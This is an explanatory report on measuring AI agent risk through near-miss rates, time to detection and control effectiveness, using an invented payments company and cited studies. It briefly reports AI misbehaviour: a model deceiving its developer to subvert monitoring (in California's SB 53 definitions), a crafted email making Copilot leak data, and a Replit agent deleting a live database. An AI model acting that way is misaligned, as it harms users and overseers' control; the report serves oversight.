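# Near misses, time to detection and control effectiveness as indicators of AI agent risk in an organisation

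## Agents, controls and risk indicators

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions through tools, such as running code, sending messages, changing records or moving money. An organisation that lets agents act on its systems needs to know whether the risk of harm is rising and whether its safeguards work. Three kinds of measure can help. Near-miss frequency is how often something almost goes wrong. Time to detection is how long a problem continues before a person or monitoring program identifies it. Control effectiveness is how much the safeguards reduce harm. A cruder measure of it is the share of known risks that the organisation counts as mitigated. Before AI agents existed, safety engineers, security teams and auditors developed these measures for refineries, aircraft, computer networks and company accounts.

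### Wrong answers and wrong actions

When a chatbot gives a customer the wrong refund policy, someone still has to act on the mistake before the company loses money, and that person may question or check it. An agent with access to the payment system can send the money itself. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a report by contributors from universities, AI companies and civil society, attributes the new risk to this ability to change things directly. How closely an organisation should monitor an agent then depends on the stakes of its actions, whether anyone can undo them, and what the agent's design allows it to do, such as choosing its own tools or keeping a memory between sessions. The report classes financial transactions, deleted data and sent messages as irreversible, although a company can sometimes recover a refund if the bank or customer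 cooperates.

Between November 2024 and February 2026, tools that edit files, run code or execute financial transactions rose from 27% to 65% of the tools agents use, according to *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026). This share measures the opportunity for harm, not how much harm occurred.

### One mistaken refund

A hypothetical payments company uses AI agents to answer customers' requests, issue refunds and edit customer records such as addresses and bank details. The agents complete 20,000 refund runs a month, where a run is one task that an agent carries out from start to finish. All figures for this company are invented.

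A customer reports that the company has charged her $40 twice. At 10:00 the AI agent handling her case enters a refund of $400 instead of $40. What happens next depends on the company's controls, which are the measures that prevent, detect or limit harm.

The payment system has a permission limit that rejects any agent's refund above $500, so the $400 refund goes through. The limit has worked as built, but it doesn't check whether a refund is correct. A monitor, a separate program that compares each refund with the original payment, detects the mismatch at 10:07 and holds the transfer. Monitors raise false alarms, so the case goes to a human reviewer. She opens it at 10:45, confirms the error and suspends the agent while a colleague checks its other refunds. She then reverses the entry and issues the correct $40. The company sends its refunds to the bank at the end of the day, so no money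 has left the company.

This was a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not because a control, a person or chance stopped it. If the monitor had been down and the customer had received and spent the $400, it would have been an incident, an event in which an agent's action caused harm (including unauthorised access or disclosure). A payment that goes out and comes back the next day falls somewhere between the two, and legal definitions of an incident differ, so the company has to write down its own rule. Near misses stopped by chance deserve more attention than they tend to get. If every control had missed the $400 and the bank had returned it because the customer's account was closed, the company would have lost nothing, but the near miss would have been much more worrying than the one the monitor caught.

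Each of the three measures describes a different aspect of the incident. For near-miss frequency, the refund counts as one event. The company divides the number of near misses by exposure, the amount of activity in which something could go wrong, to get a rate. With 24 such near misses in the month's 20,000 refund runs, the rate is 12 per 10,000 runs. Time to detection is the seven minutes from 10:00 to 10:07. Time to containment, which runs from detection until the agent can do no further harm, is another 38 minutes, because the hold stopped only one payment and the agent could still repeat the mistake with other customers.

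Control effectiveness has to be measured over many refunds. Suppose wrong refunds would cost the company $8,000 a month with no controls and $1,000 with all of them running. The $8,000 is the inherent risk, the $1,000 is the residual risk, and the controls together remove 87.5% of the expected harm. The company can look up the losses it has noticed, but it has not run the agents without controls for a month, so it has to estimate the inherent risk. Any error in that estimate carries over into every effectiveness percentage the company reports.

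The share of risks mitigated avoids this difficulty by measuring something easier. A company keeps a risk register, a list of identified risks with their owners, ratings and controls, and counts the entries it has dealt with. If it has dealt with eighteen out of twenty, the share is 90%, even if the remaining two account for most of the possible loss. The register also omits risks that nobody thought of, and it may omit risks that nobody could measure. The latter omission is presumably why Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, tell developers to track important identified risks even before they have a way to measure them.

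Srikumar and Nguyen argue that limiting what agents can do assumes an organisation can predict the failure, and that monitoring exists for the failures it cannot predict. The $400 refund partly supports this. A rule that no refund may exceed the original payment would have blocked it, and the company will surely add one now, but somebody had to think of the rule first. Monitoring is also limited by the people who review its alerts. The same article notes that security analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss critical ones. Partnership on AI concludes that no single control can catch everything and that organisations should layer them, with some acting before an action, some during it and some across several steps.

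### Performance, risk and control indicators

Risk managers divide their measures into three types. A key performance indicator (KPI) measures how well an activity meets its objective. A key risk indicator (KRI) signals a change in the level of risk. A key control indicator (KCI) measures whether a control is in place and working as required. The word "key" means only that the measure tracks an especially important risk, or tracks its risk especially well.

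The same measure can fit more than one of these definitions, depending on which team uses it. The Institute of Operational Risk's *Key Risk Indicators* (2010), guidance from a professional body, calls the distinction "largely conceptual" and illustrates this with a trading firm. Dealers make trades, a second team confirms the details with the other party, and a third team settles the payment. The number of unconfirmed trades is a control indicator for the confirmation team, since it shows work that their check has failed to finish. It is at best a performance indicator for the dealers, counting errors they made that others found. It is a risk indicator for the settlement team, because unconfirmed trades are more likely to end in a failed settlement or a default.

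The payments company can also use the number of refunds still on hold at the end of the day in three ways. The review team reads it as a KCI, the team that runs the agents reads it as a KPI, and the finance department, which will bear the loss if someone releases a bad refund in a hurry, reads it as a KRI. So readers of a dashboard that lists time to detection under "KRI" also need to know which risk the company means and who is supposed to act when the number changes.

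### Leading and lagging indicators

A leading indicator is meant to change before harm occurs, while a lagging indicator measures harm or failure that has already occurred. The Energy Institute's *Performance indicators* (2011) applies this distinction to risk controls in industrial firms. Leading indicators show whether the controls are adequate before there is a problem, and lagging indicators show how the controls performed once one occurs. Most managers want leading indicators, but the Institute of Operational Risk warns that truly leading indicators are rare and that extending a past trend into the future does not produce one.

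The distinction is also less stable than it sounds. Hopkins (2009), in *Thinking about process safety indicators*, examined how two influential documents used it. One was the inquiry that followed the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in March 2005. The other was the guide to chemical plants and other major hazards by Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, HSE's *Developing process safety indicators* (2006). Hopkins found three sorts of measure in the guide, which carry over easily to the monitor at the payments company:

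- the share of planned tests of the monitor that staff carried out on time;
- the share of those tests that the monitor failed;
- the number of wrong refunds that the monitor missed in real use.

The guide classes timely testing as a leading indicator and failure in real use as a lagging one. Failed tests are harder to classify. They are leading under the guide's formal definition, because a routine check found the problem before anything went wrong. But the guide also uses the principle that leading indicators measure inputs and lagging ones measure outcomes. Failed tests are lagging on that basis, because they show that the plant has already been running with a weakness in its protection.

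Hopkins concluded that it matters whether a measure shows how well the controls work and whether the events occur often enough to give a meaningful rate, and that the label hardly matters. A site that goes years without a death, for example, learns nothing from its annual fatality rate. He would count failures in real use wherever there are enough of them, and move back to earlier warning signs only as far as necessary to find something countable.

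At Texas City, one number was both a leading and a lagging indicator. Leaks and spills there rose 52% between 2002 and 2004, from 399 to 607. The count was a lagging indicator of pipe and valve failures, which had already happened, and a leading indicator of the 2005 explosion. One refinery cannot show how often rising leaks end in an explosion, so the sequence is a reason to investigate such a rise but not a basis for a forecast. Over the same period, the refinery's recordable injury rate was about a third of the industry average, and managers received bonuses based partly on it. That rate was a good measure of falls, trips and similar accidents, but not of explosion risk. Similarly, a drop in complaints about rude agents would not show the payments company whether its agents were misdirecting less money.

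Time to detection can also be both a lagging and a leading indicator. The Center for Internet Security's *The CIS Security Metrics* (2009), which a panel of a hundred industry experts drew up, calculates it as the average number of hours between an incident's occurrence and its discovery. The average covers only past incidents, so it would ordinarily count as a lagging indicator, but the document describes it as a leading indicator of the resilience of an organisation's defences.

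Both descriptions can be right, because they refer to different outcomes. The payments company's seven-minute detection time is a lagging indicator for the $400 refund, but it may be a leading indicator for losses from the next fault. Suppose an agent develops a persistent error and sends one wrong refund of $400 every ten minutes. If the company usually notices in half an hour, it can expect about three bad refunds, or $1,200. If it usually takes four hours, it can expect about 24, or $9,600. The average detection time from past events predicts the size of the future loss, provided that the next fault is about as visible as the old ones. It would not predict the loss from an agent that slowly corrupts bank details in customer records, which the monitor doesn't check.

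### Where the measures come from

Near-miss reporting gained much of its reputation from its use in aviation. In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 crashed into Mount Weather on its approach to Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board, after the crew misunderstood an air traffic control clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain, as Hooey recounts in *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* (2021). The United pilots told their company, but there was no channel for telling other airlines. NASA and the US aviation regulator set one up in April 1976. Reporting is voluntary and confidential, and people who report an inadvertent violation get some protection from penalties.

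A change in the number of near-miss reports may not reflect a change in danger. Reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) fell 39%, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, because the pandemic grounded aircraft and reduced exposure. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* gives an intake of about 400 reports a month in the early days and 8,841 a month in 2023, but that growth depends on traffic and people's willingness to report as well as on danger. Charles Billings, who helped to design the system, thought its value lay in careful study of the narratives, not in counting events. A company that tracks its near misses as a rate should therefore keep the narratives too.

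Detection time comes from computer security and from running software services, where the problem is as likely to be an outage as an attack. TechTarget's *mean time to detect (MTTD)*, a trade-press explainer, lists IT faults, including one that staff found in 15 minutes and another that took 406 minutes. In security, detection often takes days. In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) reports that among the intrusions the security firm Mandiant investigated in 2025, the median time an attacker spent inside before detection rose from 11 days to 14. Yet the share of cases in which the victim first found the evidence itself, rather than hearing of it from outsiders, also rose, from 43% to 52%. Kutscher attributes the longer times to attackers getting better at hiding, which would mean that detection time rose even though defenders were improving.

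Control testing comes from audit and risk management. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for auditing listed companies in the United States, and its *AS 2201 ARM Amendment* has auditors state that they tested both the design and the operating effectiveness of a company's controls over financial reporting. The refund case shows why both matter, because the permission limit operated faultlessly but was badly designed for the error that occurred. An indicator that recorded only whether the limit was switched on would have shown 100% throughout the morning.

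Suppose that the company's near misses fall next month from 12 to 6 per 10,000 runs. The agents may be making fewer mistakes. But the rate could also fall because the monitor has stopped working on half of the refunds, because busy reviewers log only every second case, or because a batch of easy cases has doubled the number of runs. A manager deciding whether to raise the agents' refund limit can't tell from the rate alone which of these happened. Changes in time to detection and control effectiveness are ambiguous in the same way. For all three indicators, she needs to know what she can conclude from a change and what other information she needs to support that conclusion.

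## Defining and counting near misses

The payments company's rate of 12 near misses per 10,000 refund runs depends on what its staff agree to call a near miss, and there is no standard definition. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compared the definitions in laws and public databases in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. They found that most definitions written for policy cover only events that caused harm, while broader ones also include events that could have caused it.

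### Which events the definitions include

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that drafts common policy standards, distinguishes AI incidents from AI hazards. Its paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. Harm to property includes financial loss. If such harm could plausibly have followed but did not, the event is an AI hazard. Hazards include standing conditions as well as near misses, so a count of hazards is not a count of near misses. For example, a refund agent with a badly set permission limit is a hazard before it has processed any refunds.

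The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets a higher bar by defining a "serious incident" as a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers of high-risk systems must report these events to the authorities, with deadlines that depend on the harm, but they do not have to report near misses. (The EU has since amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), so a company with reporting duties should check the current text.) The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists an early warning system for regulators as the first objective of this reporting. Excluding near misses fits poorly with that objective, because a report triggered only by harm may help protect later victims but comes too late for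 the first.

California's SB 53, which applies to developers of the most advanced AI models, goes slightly further. A California State Assembly analysis of the bill lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three require harm, such as the theft of a model's weights that results in death or injury. The fourth requires no harm, and occurs when a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this. The deception must also show a materially increased risk of catastrophe, as Sidhu and colleagues explain. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition.

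The AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection of reported events, includes cases of "near harm". The current *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) uses this term when an AI system helped create a chain of events that could readily have caused harm, but an external factor prevented it. An example is a robot that moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, the event usually doesn't count as near harm, because a built-in safeguard prevented the harm.

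The choice between these definitions can change the count greatly. In the invented month with 24 near misses, suppose that the company's controls stopped 21 of the wrong refunds, employees happened to notice and stop two, and the bank returned one because the customer's account was closed. Three more wrong refunds, totalling about $1,000, reached customers who kept the money.

| Definition | Events it covers in that month | Count |
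|---|---|---|
| EU "serious incident" | None, because the losses are too small | 0 |
| OECD "AI incident" | The three refunds that customers kept | 3 |
| AIID "incident" | Those three, plus the three that people or chance stopped | 6 |
| Harm plus every near miss | The three losses and all 24 near misses | 27 |

The same thing happens with real data. The AI Incident Database has a breakdown of 100 of its incidents in which 41 caused harm, 15 were near misses and 44 were unclear. Including near misses raises the count from 41 to 56, but the unclear cases could move it much further. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, catalogued 487 publicly disclosed events involving AI agents. In 336 of them a generative AI system itself took the action, and only 81 of those caused harm. Most of the others were weaknesses that researchers had found or demonstrated. (The employer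 of Kumar and colleagues sells security products for agents, which they disclose as a conflict of interest.)

The company needs the broadest of these counts for its own records because it wants to know how often it depends on its monitor. AIID's editors leave out events that a safeguard handled, which makes sense for a public archive of things that went wrong. Under their rule, the $400 refund that the monitor held would probably not be counted. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, also count near misses as incidents. They list evaluating safety measures and estimating risks for insurance among the uses of incident reports, and both are easier with more events to study.

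### Blocked actions, alerts and near misses

The broad definition risks counting everything a control does as a near miss. A blocked action is one that a control refused, and an alert is a monitor's signal that something may be wrong. Neither counts as a near miss until someone has confirmed that harm would otherwise have followed.

In the invented month, the permission limit blocked 60 refunds above $500. Fifty-six were correct refunds for expensive purchases, which an employee then approved, and four were mistakes. The monitor raised 180 alerts. False alarms accounted for 150 of them, and the other 30 came from 17 wrong refunds, some of which triggered two alerts each. The monitor's precision, the share of its alerts that prove to be real problems, was therefore one in six. A dashboard that added the alerts to the blocked actions would show 240 events, ten times the number of near misses.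 It would also omit the three near misses that neither control caught, which the company most needs to study.

Published figures often count only alerts. Codenotary, which sells monitoring software for AI agents, claims that about 7% of the more than three million agent interactions it monitors each day trigger a detection. Techzine calculated that this amounts to roughly 210,000 "potentially unsafe or non-compliant" events a day. The detections include exposed passwords and attempts to act outside approved limits, but also excessive use of tokens (the units of text that a model processes) and abnormal numbers of retries, which may cost money but harm nobody. The claim comes with no figure for how many detections people confirmed. The percentage also depends on whether interactions or whole runs are counted. If a run contains 20 interactions and each has an independent 7% chance of a detection,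 about 77% of runs will contain at least one.

Some blocked actions are near misses. Suppose an agent assigned to correct one customer's address requests the whole customer table, and the database refuses. The company's definition of an incident counts unauthorised access as harm, so this is a near miss even though the agent then finishes the job properly. If the job required the whole table, the refusal resulted from a badly set permission and should be listed separately.

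Demonstrations also belong on a separate list. In June 2025 researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak data without the user clicking on the malicious content. Kumar and colleagues class this as a demonstrated capability because nobody documented harm to a customer. They use "realised harm" for a case reported a month later, in which a coding agent on the software platform Replit deleted a live database. A company should apply the same rule to its own tests. If staff plant a fake refund error to see whether the monitor reacts, they should not count it as a near miss.

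### What to record about each event

A near-miss record needs to state what happened, how bad it could have been, what stopped it and whether it repeats an earlier event. Staff should write the rules for judging each of these before they start counting, because it is tempting to settle borderline cases in whichever way improves the quarter's figures.

The definition of a near miss should not require an attacker. *Beyond Predictable Paths*, a 2026 paper on reporting AI security incidents, points out that conventional security reporting assumes a clear attacker and victim, but an agent can misread $40 as $400 without anyone attacking it. Kumar and colleagues found 92 failures in their catalogue with no adversary, and 87 of them caused harm. That proportion is a poor measure of how dangerous such failures are, because the harmless ones seldom become public, but the catalogue does show that a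 log limited to attacks would leave out many failures.

Severity means the harm that would have followed if nothing had stopped the event. For the held refund this is $400. For a wrong bank account number in a customer's record, it could be every later payment to that customer until someone noticed. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* includes reversibility and the potential to recur among the dimensions of harm, and both distinguish these two cases better than the amount of the first payment does. Staff should also record how many working controls were left when the event ended. If the permission limit rejects an agent's attempt at a $40,000 refund, the monitor could still have caught it. If a $400 refund is stopped only because an employee happens to glance at the screen, no working control was left. The first event could have caused more harm, but the second had fewer controls left, so the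 company would lose useful information by combining the two measures into a single score.

If a company records what stopped each near miss, it can see a deterioration that the total may not show. A month with 24 near misses, 21 of them stopped by controls, is much better than a month with 24 of which ten were stopped by luck. A company can get much better information on this from its own logs than from public data. Kumar and colleagues catalogued 487 events, and for 390 of them the sources gave no information about how the controls performed. They add that people seldom report controls that held.

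Repeats are harder. If one faulty instruction makes an agent enter 30 wrong bank accounts in an hour, is that one near miss or 30? Sidhu and colleagues list this among the open problems of the field. Database editors have had to choose anyway:

- AIID attaches every news report about the same event to one incident. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, put the result at over 750 incidents from more than 3,000 reports.
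- AIID also has a category called "variant" for a new event with the same system, similar causes and similar harm. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* introduced it because some AI systems produce incidents in large numbers.
- Kumar and colleagues merged 115 duplicates among 602 candidates to reach their 487 records, and gave a whole campaign of attacks one record however many victims it had.

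The last of these rules keeps one noisy campaign from dominating the count, but it gives an event with one victim the same weight as an event with thousands. The company can record both the number of distinct faults and the number of runs each one affected, so the faulty instruction would count as one fault and 30 affected runs. Distinct faults are the better basis for a rate, for a statistical reason explained below, and the number of affected runs shows how far each fault spread.

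### From a count to a rate

To turn the count into a rate, the company should divide near misses by exposure, a measure of the opportunities for the harm in question. For example, the AI Incident Database cites an 81-fold fall since 1970 in aviation deaths per passenger mile. For wrong refunds, the company can divide by refund runs. For wrong bank details, it should divide by the runs that edited customer records, since a run that only answers a question about opening hours cannot corrupt a bank account number.

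Runs are a convenient unit, but they can change in length. An agent that goes from three changes per run to 12 has four times as many chances to go wrong, so dividing by runs would make it look more dangerous per task even if it is no worse per change. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) proposes recording each attempt by an agent and whether a control blocked it or it took effect. Analysts can then estimate the chance of trouble at an agent's first attempt, its second and so on, and treat a run that stopped at its step limit as unfinished instead of safe. None of the evaluations and incident reports that the paper audited contained enough detail for this.

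In an invented example, a company's agents completed 40,000 runs that edited customer records from January to March, and staff logged 12 near misses, most of them wrong bank details that someone corrected before a payment went out. From April to June, staff logged 18 near misses in 90,000 such runs. Although the count rose by half, the rate fell by a third, from 3 to 2 per 10,000 runs.

An apparent improvement may be due to chance, because small counts of rare events vary even when the risk stays the same. The usual model is the Poisson distribution, which assumes that events occur independently and at a steady average rate. It gives a 95% interval for the underlying average, based on the count. For a count of 12, the lower limit is the average at which 12 or more events would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the average at which 12 or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the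 time.

| Period | Runs | Near misses | Rate per 10,000 runs | 95% interval for the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 40,000 | 12 | 3.0 | 1.6 to 5.2 |
| April to June | 90,000 | 18 | 2.0 | 1.2 to 3.2 |

The intervals overlap a good deal, but two intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference between the rates is real, so it is worth comparing the periods directly. If the risk per run never changed, each of the 30 near misses had a 40-in-130 chance of falling between January and March, so about nine would be expected there. Twelve or more would fall there by luck about 18% of the time. An approximate 95% interval for the change in the rate runs from a fall of two thirds to a rise of nearly 40%, so the company can't yet say that its agents have become safer.

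With ten times as many runs and near misses, the intervals would be about 2.5 to 3.6 and 1.7 to 2.3, and would no longer overlap. Few companies can wait for that much data, and more serious types of event tend to be rarer. Even zero near misses in 40,000 runs would be compatible with a rate of up to 0.9 per 10,000.

These intervals are also too narrow if the events are not independent, as will often be the case with AI agents. Copies of the same agent share the same model and instructions, so one fault can produce a burst of near misses. Distinct faults are therefore a better basis for the rate than affected runs. Kumar and colleagues had a similar problem because many records in their catalogue came from the same few publishers. They found that 24% of events caused harm, with a standard interval of 20% to 29% when records were treated as independent. Resampling whole publishers instead of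 single records widened the interval to 15% to 38%.

### Near misses that nobody recorded

The Poisson interval allows for chance but not for missing records. Call the share of near misses that staff record the capture rate. Suppose it was 80% from January to March, and that it fell to 40% from April to June because the team was busier. Then the 12 recorded near misses stood for 15 real ones and the 18 stood for 45:

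- January to March: 12 ÷ 0.8 = 15 near misses in 40,000 runs, or 3.75 per 10,000
- April to June: 18 ÷ 0.4 = 45 near misses in 90,000 runs, or 5 per 10,000

The recorded rate fell by a third while the true rate rose by a third, so a manager who relied on the recorded rate would give the agents more freedom as they became more dangerous.

To estimate capture, the company can have people look for near misses in a sample of agent logs and check how many were already on record. Near misses are so rare that even a simple random sample of 9,000 of the 90,000 runs would contain only four or five, so it makes more sense to search runs where they are likely. Suppose staff check every run after which someone changed a customer's bank details back within a day, and they find 40 near misses, of which 16 were on record. Capture is then 40%, with a 95% interval of about 26% to 55%, so the 18 recorded near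 misses imply a true total of about 32 to 68. The search also misses errors that nobody corrected, so staff should read a smaller random sample of the remaining runs too.

Another method is to compare two sources that find near misses independently. Suppose the company sends customers an automatic message whenever their bank details change, and from April to June their replies reveal 20 near misses. Eight of those, or 40%, are also among the 18 in the staff log. If the log contains the same share of all near misses, the total is 18 ÷ 0.4, or 45. The two sources together contain only 30 different events, so the method implies another 15 that neither source found.

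Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from repeated trapping, and it fails there for the same reasons. If staff log a near miss because a customer complained, the lists overlap too much and the calculation overestimates capture. It underestimates capture when the lists overlap too little, for example because staff mostly notice wrong addresses while customers mostly notice wrong bank accounts. Some events are invisible to both groups, such as a change to a field that customers never see. Kumar and colleagues declined to estimate the number of undisclosed events from their 115 duplicates because their sources overlapped and were not a random sample.

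Differences in capture can also create patterns that have nothing to do with risk. In the same catalogue, 8% of the events involving AI assistants caused harm, against 54% of those involving fully autonomous agents. The two groups of events came from different sources. Researchers who had found or demonstrated a weakness supplied 76 of the 83 assistant events, and such events almost never involve harm. Most of the events involving fully autonomous agents were attacks or failures in real use. When Kumar and colleagues gave each group in the full catalogue the same mix of sources, the share of events that caused harm was between 34% and 45%, with no steady rise as autonomy increased. The company could likewise mistake a difference in logging for a difference in risk if it compared a team that logs every trivial slip with a team that logs only narrow escapes.

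### Blame, feedback and targets

How many near misses get recorded depends heavily on whether people want to report them. An employee who wrote an AI agent's instructions or approved its access may be reluctant to report its near misses, because doing so could reveal her own mistake and harm her career.

Aviation authorities try to remove this deterrent. Annex 13 of the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets international rules for accident investigation, requires near misses to be investigated under a no-blame principle, according to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026). The volume of reports to NASA's confidential system is good evidence that people will report their own errors on similar terms, though it doesn't show how much the protection increases reporting. According to Kumar and colleagues, NASA warns that its reports cannot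 be used to estimate how often events happen or to establish a stable trend.

Some AI developers have copied part of this arrangement. Sidhu and colleagues surveyed the published safety policies of 11 companies and found that some, including Anthropic and xAI, let employees raise concerns anonymously. These channels are for possible breaches of the companies' safety commitments, not for everyday near misses. The survey found no widely adopted system for tracking near misses in AI, whereas such tracking is a formal part of how mature high-risk industries detect problems.

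Employees who never hear what came of their near-miss reports have little reason to keep filing them. If the company tells an employee that her report led to a new check on bank details, she has some evidence that it was worth the time. Encouragement can also increase reporting without any change in risk. AIID, for example, has a leaderboard of the people who submit the most reports. This is a sensible way to build an archive, but it is also a good reason not to treat AIID's yearly totals as a trend in risk.

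A target for fewer near misses can discourage reporting. Suppose the head of the records team promises the board no more than ten near misses a quarter, when 45 actually occur and 40% are captured. She can reach the target by cutting the actual number to 25, which takes new checks and probably slower agents. She can also reach it without changing the agents, by letting capture fall to 22%. The board sees ten near misses in both cases. Capture can fall without anyone lying if staff sense that reports are unwelcome and start deciding that borderline cases don't count. One sign of this is a fall in reported minor near misses with no fall in serious ones, because minor events are easier to leave out.

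### Automatic logging

Software, however, can record agents' actions whether or not anyone reports them. NASA relied on pilots to describe what happened in the cockpit, but an agent's tool calls can go straight into a log. The log gives the company an exact count of runs, preserves events that an embarrassed employee would have left out, and makes the sampling methods above possible.

But an organisation can't count near misses from a log of actions alone. The log records the new bank account number and the time of the change, but somebody has to check with the customer or compare documents to establish that the number was wrong. A monitor can do part of that work, and then the count depends on the monitor's settings. If engineers make it more sensitive, recorded near misses will rise.

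Reviewers still have some discretion after an event is logged. A reviewer who wants fewer near misses on record for the quarter can no longer leave an event out of the log, but she can close the alert as a false alarm. The company can check for this by having someone outside the team review a sample of closed alerts without seeing the original decisions.

Finally, some problems never trigger a monitor. Yan and colleagues (2025), cited by Sidhu and colleagues, studied failures in cloud services that run generative AI and found that people, not automated monitors, had reported 38.3% of them. The proportion at a payments company could be quite different, but a customer whose refund went to a stranger's account will often notice before any software detects the error. Whether the company hears about it depends on whether she can easily reach someone and whether that person writes it down.

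## Measuring time to detection

To measure time to detection, the payments company has to establish when each event started and when someone noticed it. The start is usually harder to establish, because an error that a customer reports today may have begun weeks ago.

### The timeline of an incident

In another invented case, an engineer gives the company's agents new instructions at 17:00 on Monday. A mistake in the instructions makes an agent copy one customer's bank account number into the next customer's record. No agent edits bank details overnight, so the first wrong number appears on Tuesday morning.

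| Timestamp | What happened | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | An agent wrote the first wrong account number | Tuesday 09:00 |
| First recorded evidence | The log of that change reached the company's central records | Tuesday 09:10 |
| Alert | A monitor noticed that two customers had the same account number | Tuesday 10:55 |
| Human recognition | A reviewer opened the alert and confirmed the error | Tuesday 11:00 |
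| Containment | She suspended the agents and froze payments to the affected customers | Tuesday 11:30 |
| Notification | The company told those customers | Wednesday 15:00 |
| Disclosure | The company published an account of the incident | Three weeks later |

The company could truthfully report that it detected the error in five minutes if it measured from the alert. Detection took 1 hour 50 minutes measured from the first recorded evidence, two hours from the first wrong account number, and 18 hours from the faulty instructions.

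The shorter intervals are still worth recording because they show where the delay arose. The log took ten minutes to arrive, the monitor took another 105 to raise an alert, and the reviewer took five to open it. An engineer who wants faster detection should work on the monitor, since hiring more reviewers would save at most five minutes.

Time to detection runs from onset until someone or something able to trigger a response recognises the event, so here it is two hours. The monitor that caught the $400 refund could hold the payment itself, so detection came as soon as it found the mismatch. The monitor for bank details can only add an alert to a queue, which stops nothing until somebody reads it. The faulty instructions were a hazard from Monday evening, but nothing went wrong until an agent acted on them. The company should also record when the hazard began, because testing the instructions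 on Monday could have prevented the incident.

Time to containment is another 30 minutes. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, lists it among the measures a company can calculate from its agents' logs. For the customers, the important interval is the full two and a half hours from onset to containment, because the agents could keep corrupting records throughout that time.

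The law may set a deadline for notification. As Sidhu and colleagues set out, the EU AI Act as adopted in 2024 allows two days for reporting a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for other serious incidents. California's SB 53 allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Both laws count the time from when the company learns of the incident, so a company could meet every deadline even if it took months to detect an incident.

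Often nobody knows when an incident began. Nash (2022), in *Rethinking Reliability*, a talk based on a public database of software failures, calls the duration of an incident "fuzzy on both ends" because somebody has to decide when it started and when it ended. Data breaches have the same problem. *Statistical Modeling of Data Breach Risks* (2022) used notices that companies had filed in California to calculate the time from breach to identification, but 36.65% of the notices lacked one of the two dates. *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency* (2023) had to combine the delay before discovery with the delay before notification because Maine was the only state with three years of breaches with discovery dates.

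A company that drops events with unknown start times will probably lose some of those that took longest to detect, such as errors that began before it kept proper logs. Recording a range of possible start times is better. If an account number was right on 1 January and wrong on 15 January, the error began between those dates, and the company can calculate the shortest and longest possible detection times.

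### Averages and long delays

Suppose that the company recorded five events in the first quarter of the year, with detection times of 5 minutes, 10 minutes, 20 minutes, 2 hours and 45 days. The median, or middle value, is 20 minutes. For the mean, the company converts everything to minutes and divides the total by five:

(5 + 10 + 20 + 120 + 64,800) ÷ 5 = 12,991 minutes, or about nine days

The mean time to detection (MTTD) was nine days, but none of the five events took close to nine days to detect. The longest accounts for 99.8% of the total time, and the other four averaged 39 minutes. The MTTD is therefore high because of one bad case, even though the company found most of the errors quickly.

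The median has the opposite weakness, since it would still be 20 minutes if the longest event had lasted three hours or three years. The company should therefore also report a high percentile, such as the time within which it detected 90% of events. With only five events, the 90th percentile depends on the formula. The usual spreadsheet method interpolates between the two longest times and gives 27 days, whereas a method that picks one of the observed times gives 45 days. A percentile becomes useful with perhaps 50 events or more. With fewer, the company might as well list every detection time. It should always report the longest case separately, because somebody needs to find out why it lasted so long.

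Results by severity matter because the events may have little in common. Suppose the three with the shortest detection times were wrong refunds of a few hundred dollars, which the monitor caught, and the other two were wrong bank details. The overall median then describes only the refund errors. If the company has more small refund errors next quarter, its median will probably fall even if wrong bank details go unnoticed for as long as before.

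However, a long delay is not always serious. Nash compared duration with severity for about 7,000 software incidents and found no meaningful correlation. In her data, one company's 116-hour incident consisted of updating some logs.

### Whether the average can show an improvement

A manager who buys a better monitor will want to see mean time to detection (MTTD) fall. Software companies have long used a similar average, mean time to resolve (MTTR), which runs from the start of an outage until someone fixes it. In a 2021 report for Google, *Incident Metrics in SRE*, Davidovič tested whether such averages can reveal a real improvement.

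A researcher took incident durations from three companies and ran a Monte Carlo simulation for each. In every run, he split the company's incidents at random into two groups, shortened every incident in one group by 10%, and compared the two means. Despite this improvement, the shortened group had the longer mean in 38% of the runs for one company, 40% for another and 20% for the third, according to *What Are MTTx Metrics Good For?*, an article by the software vendor Blameless that quotes the results. *The Scary Truth About Incident Metrics* (Nash, 2022) reports that the company with the 20% error rate had by far the most incidents, 609 in 2019 against 173 and 103 for the others.

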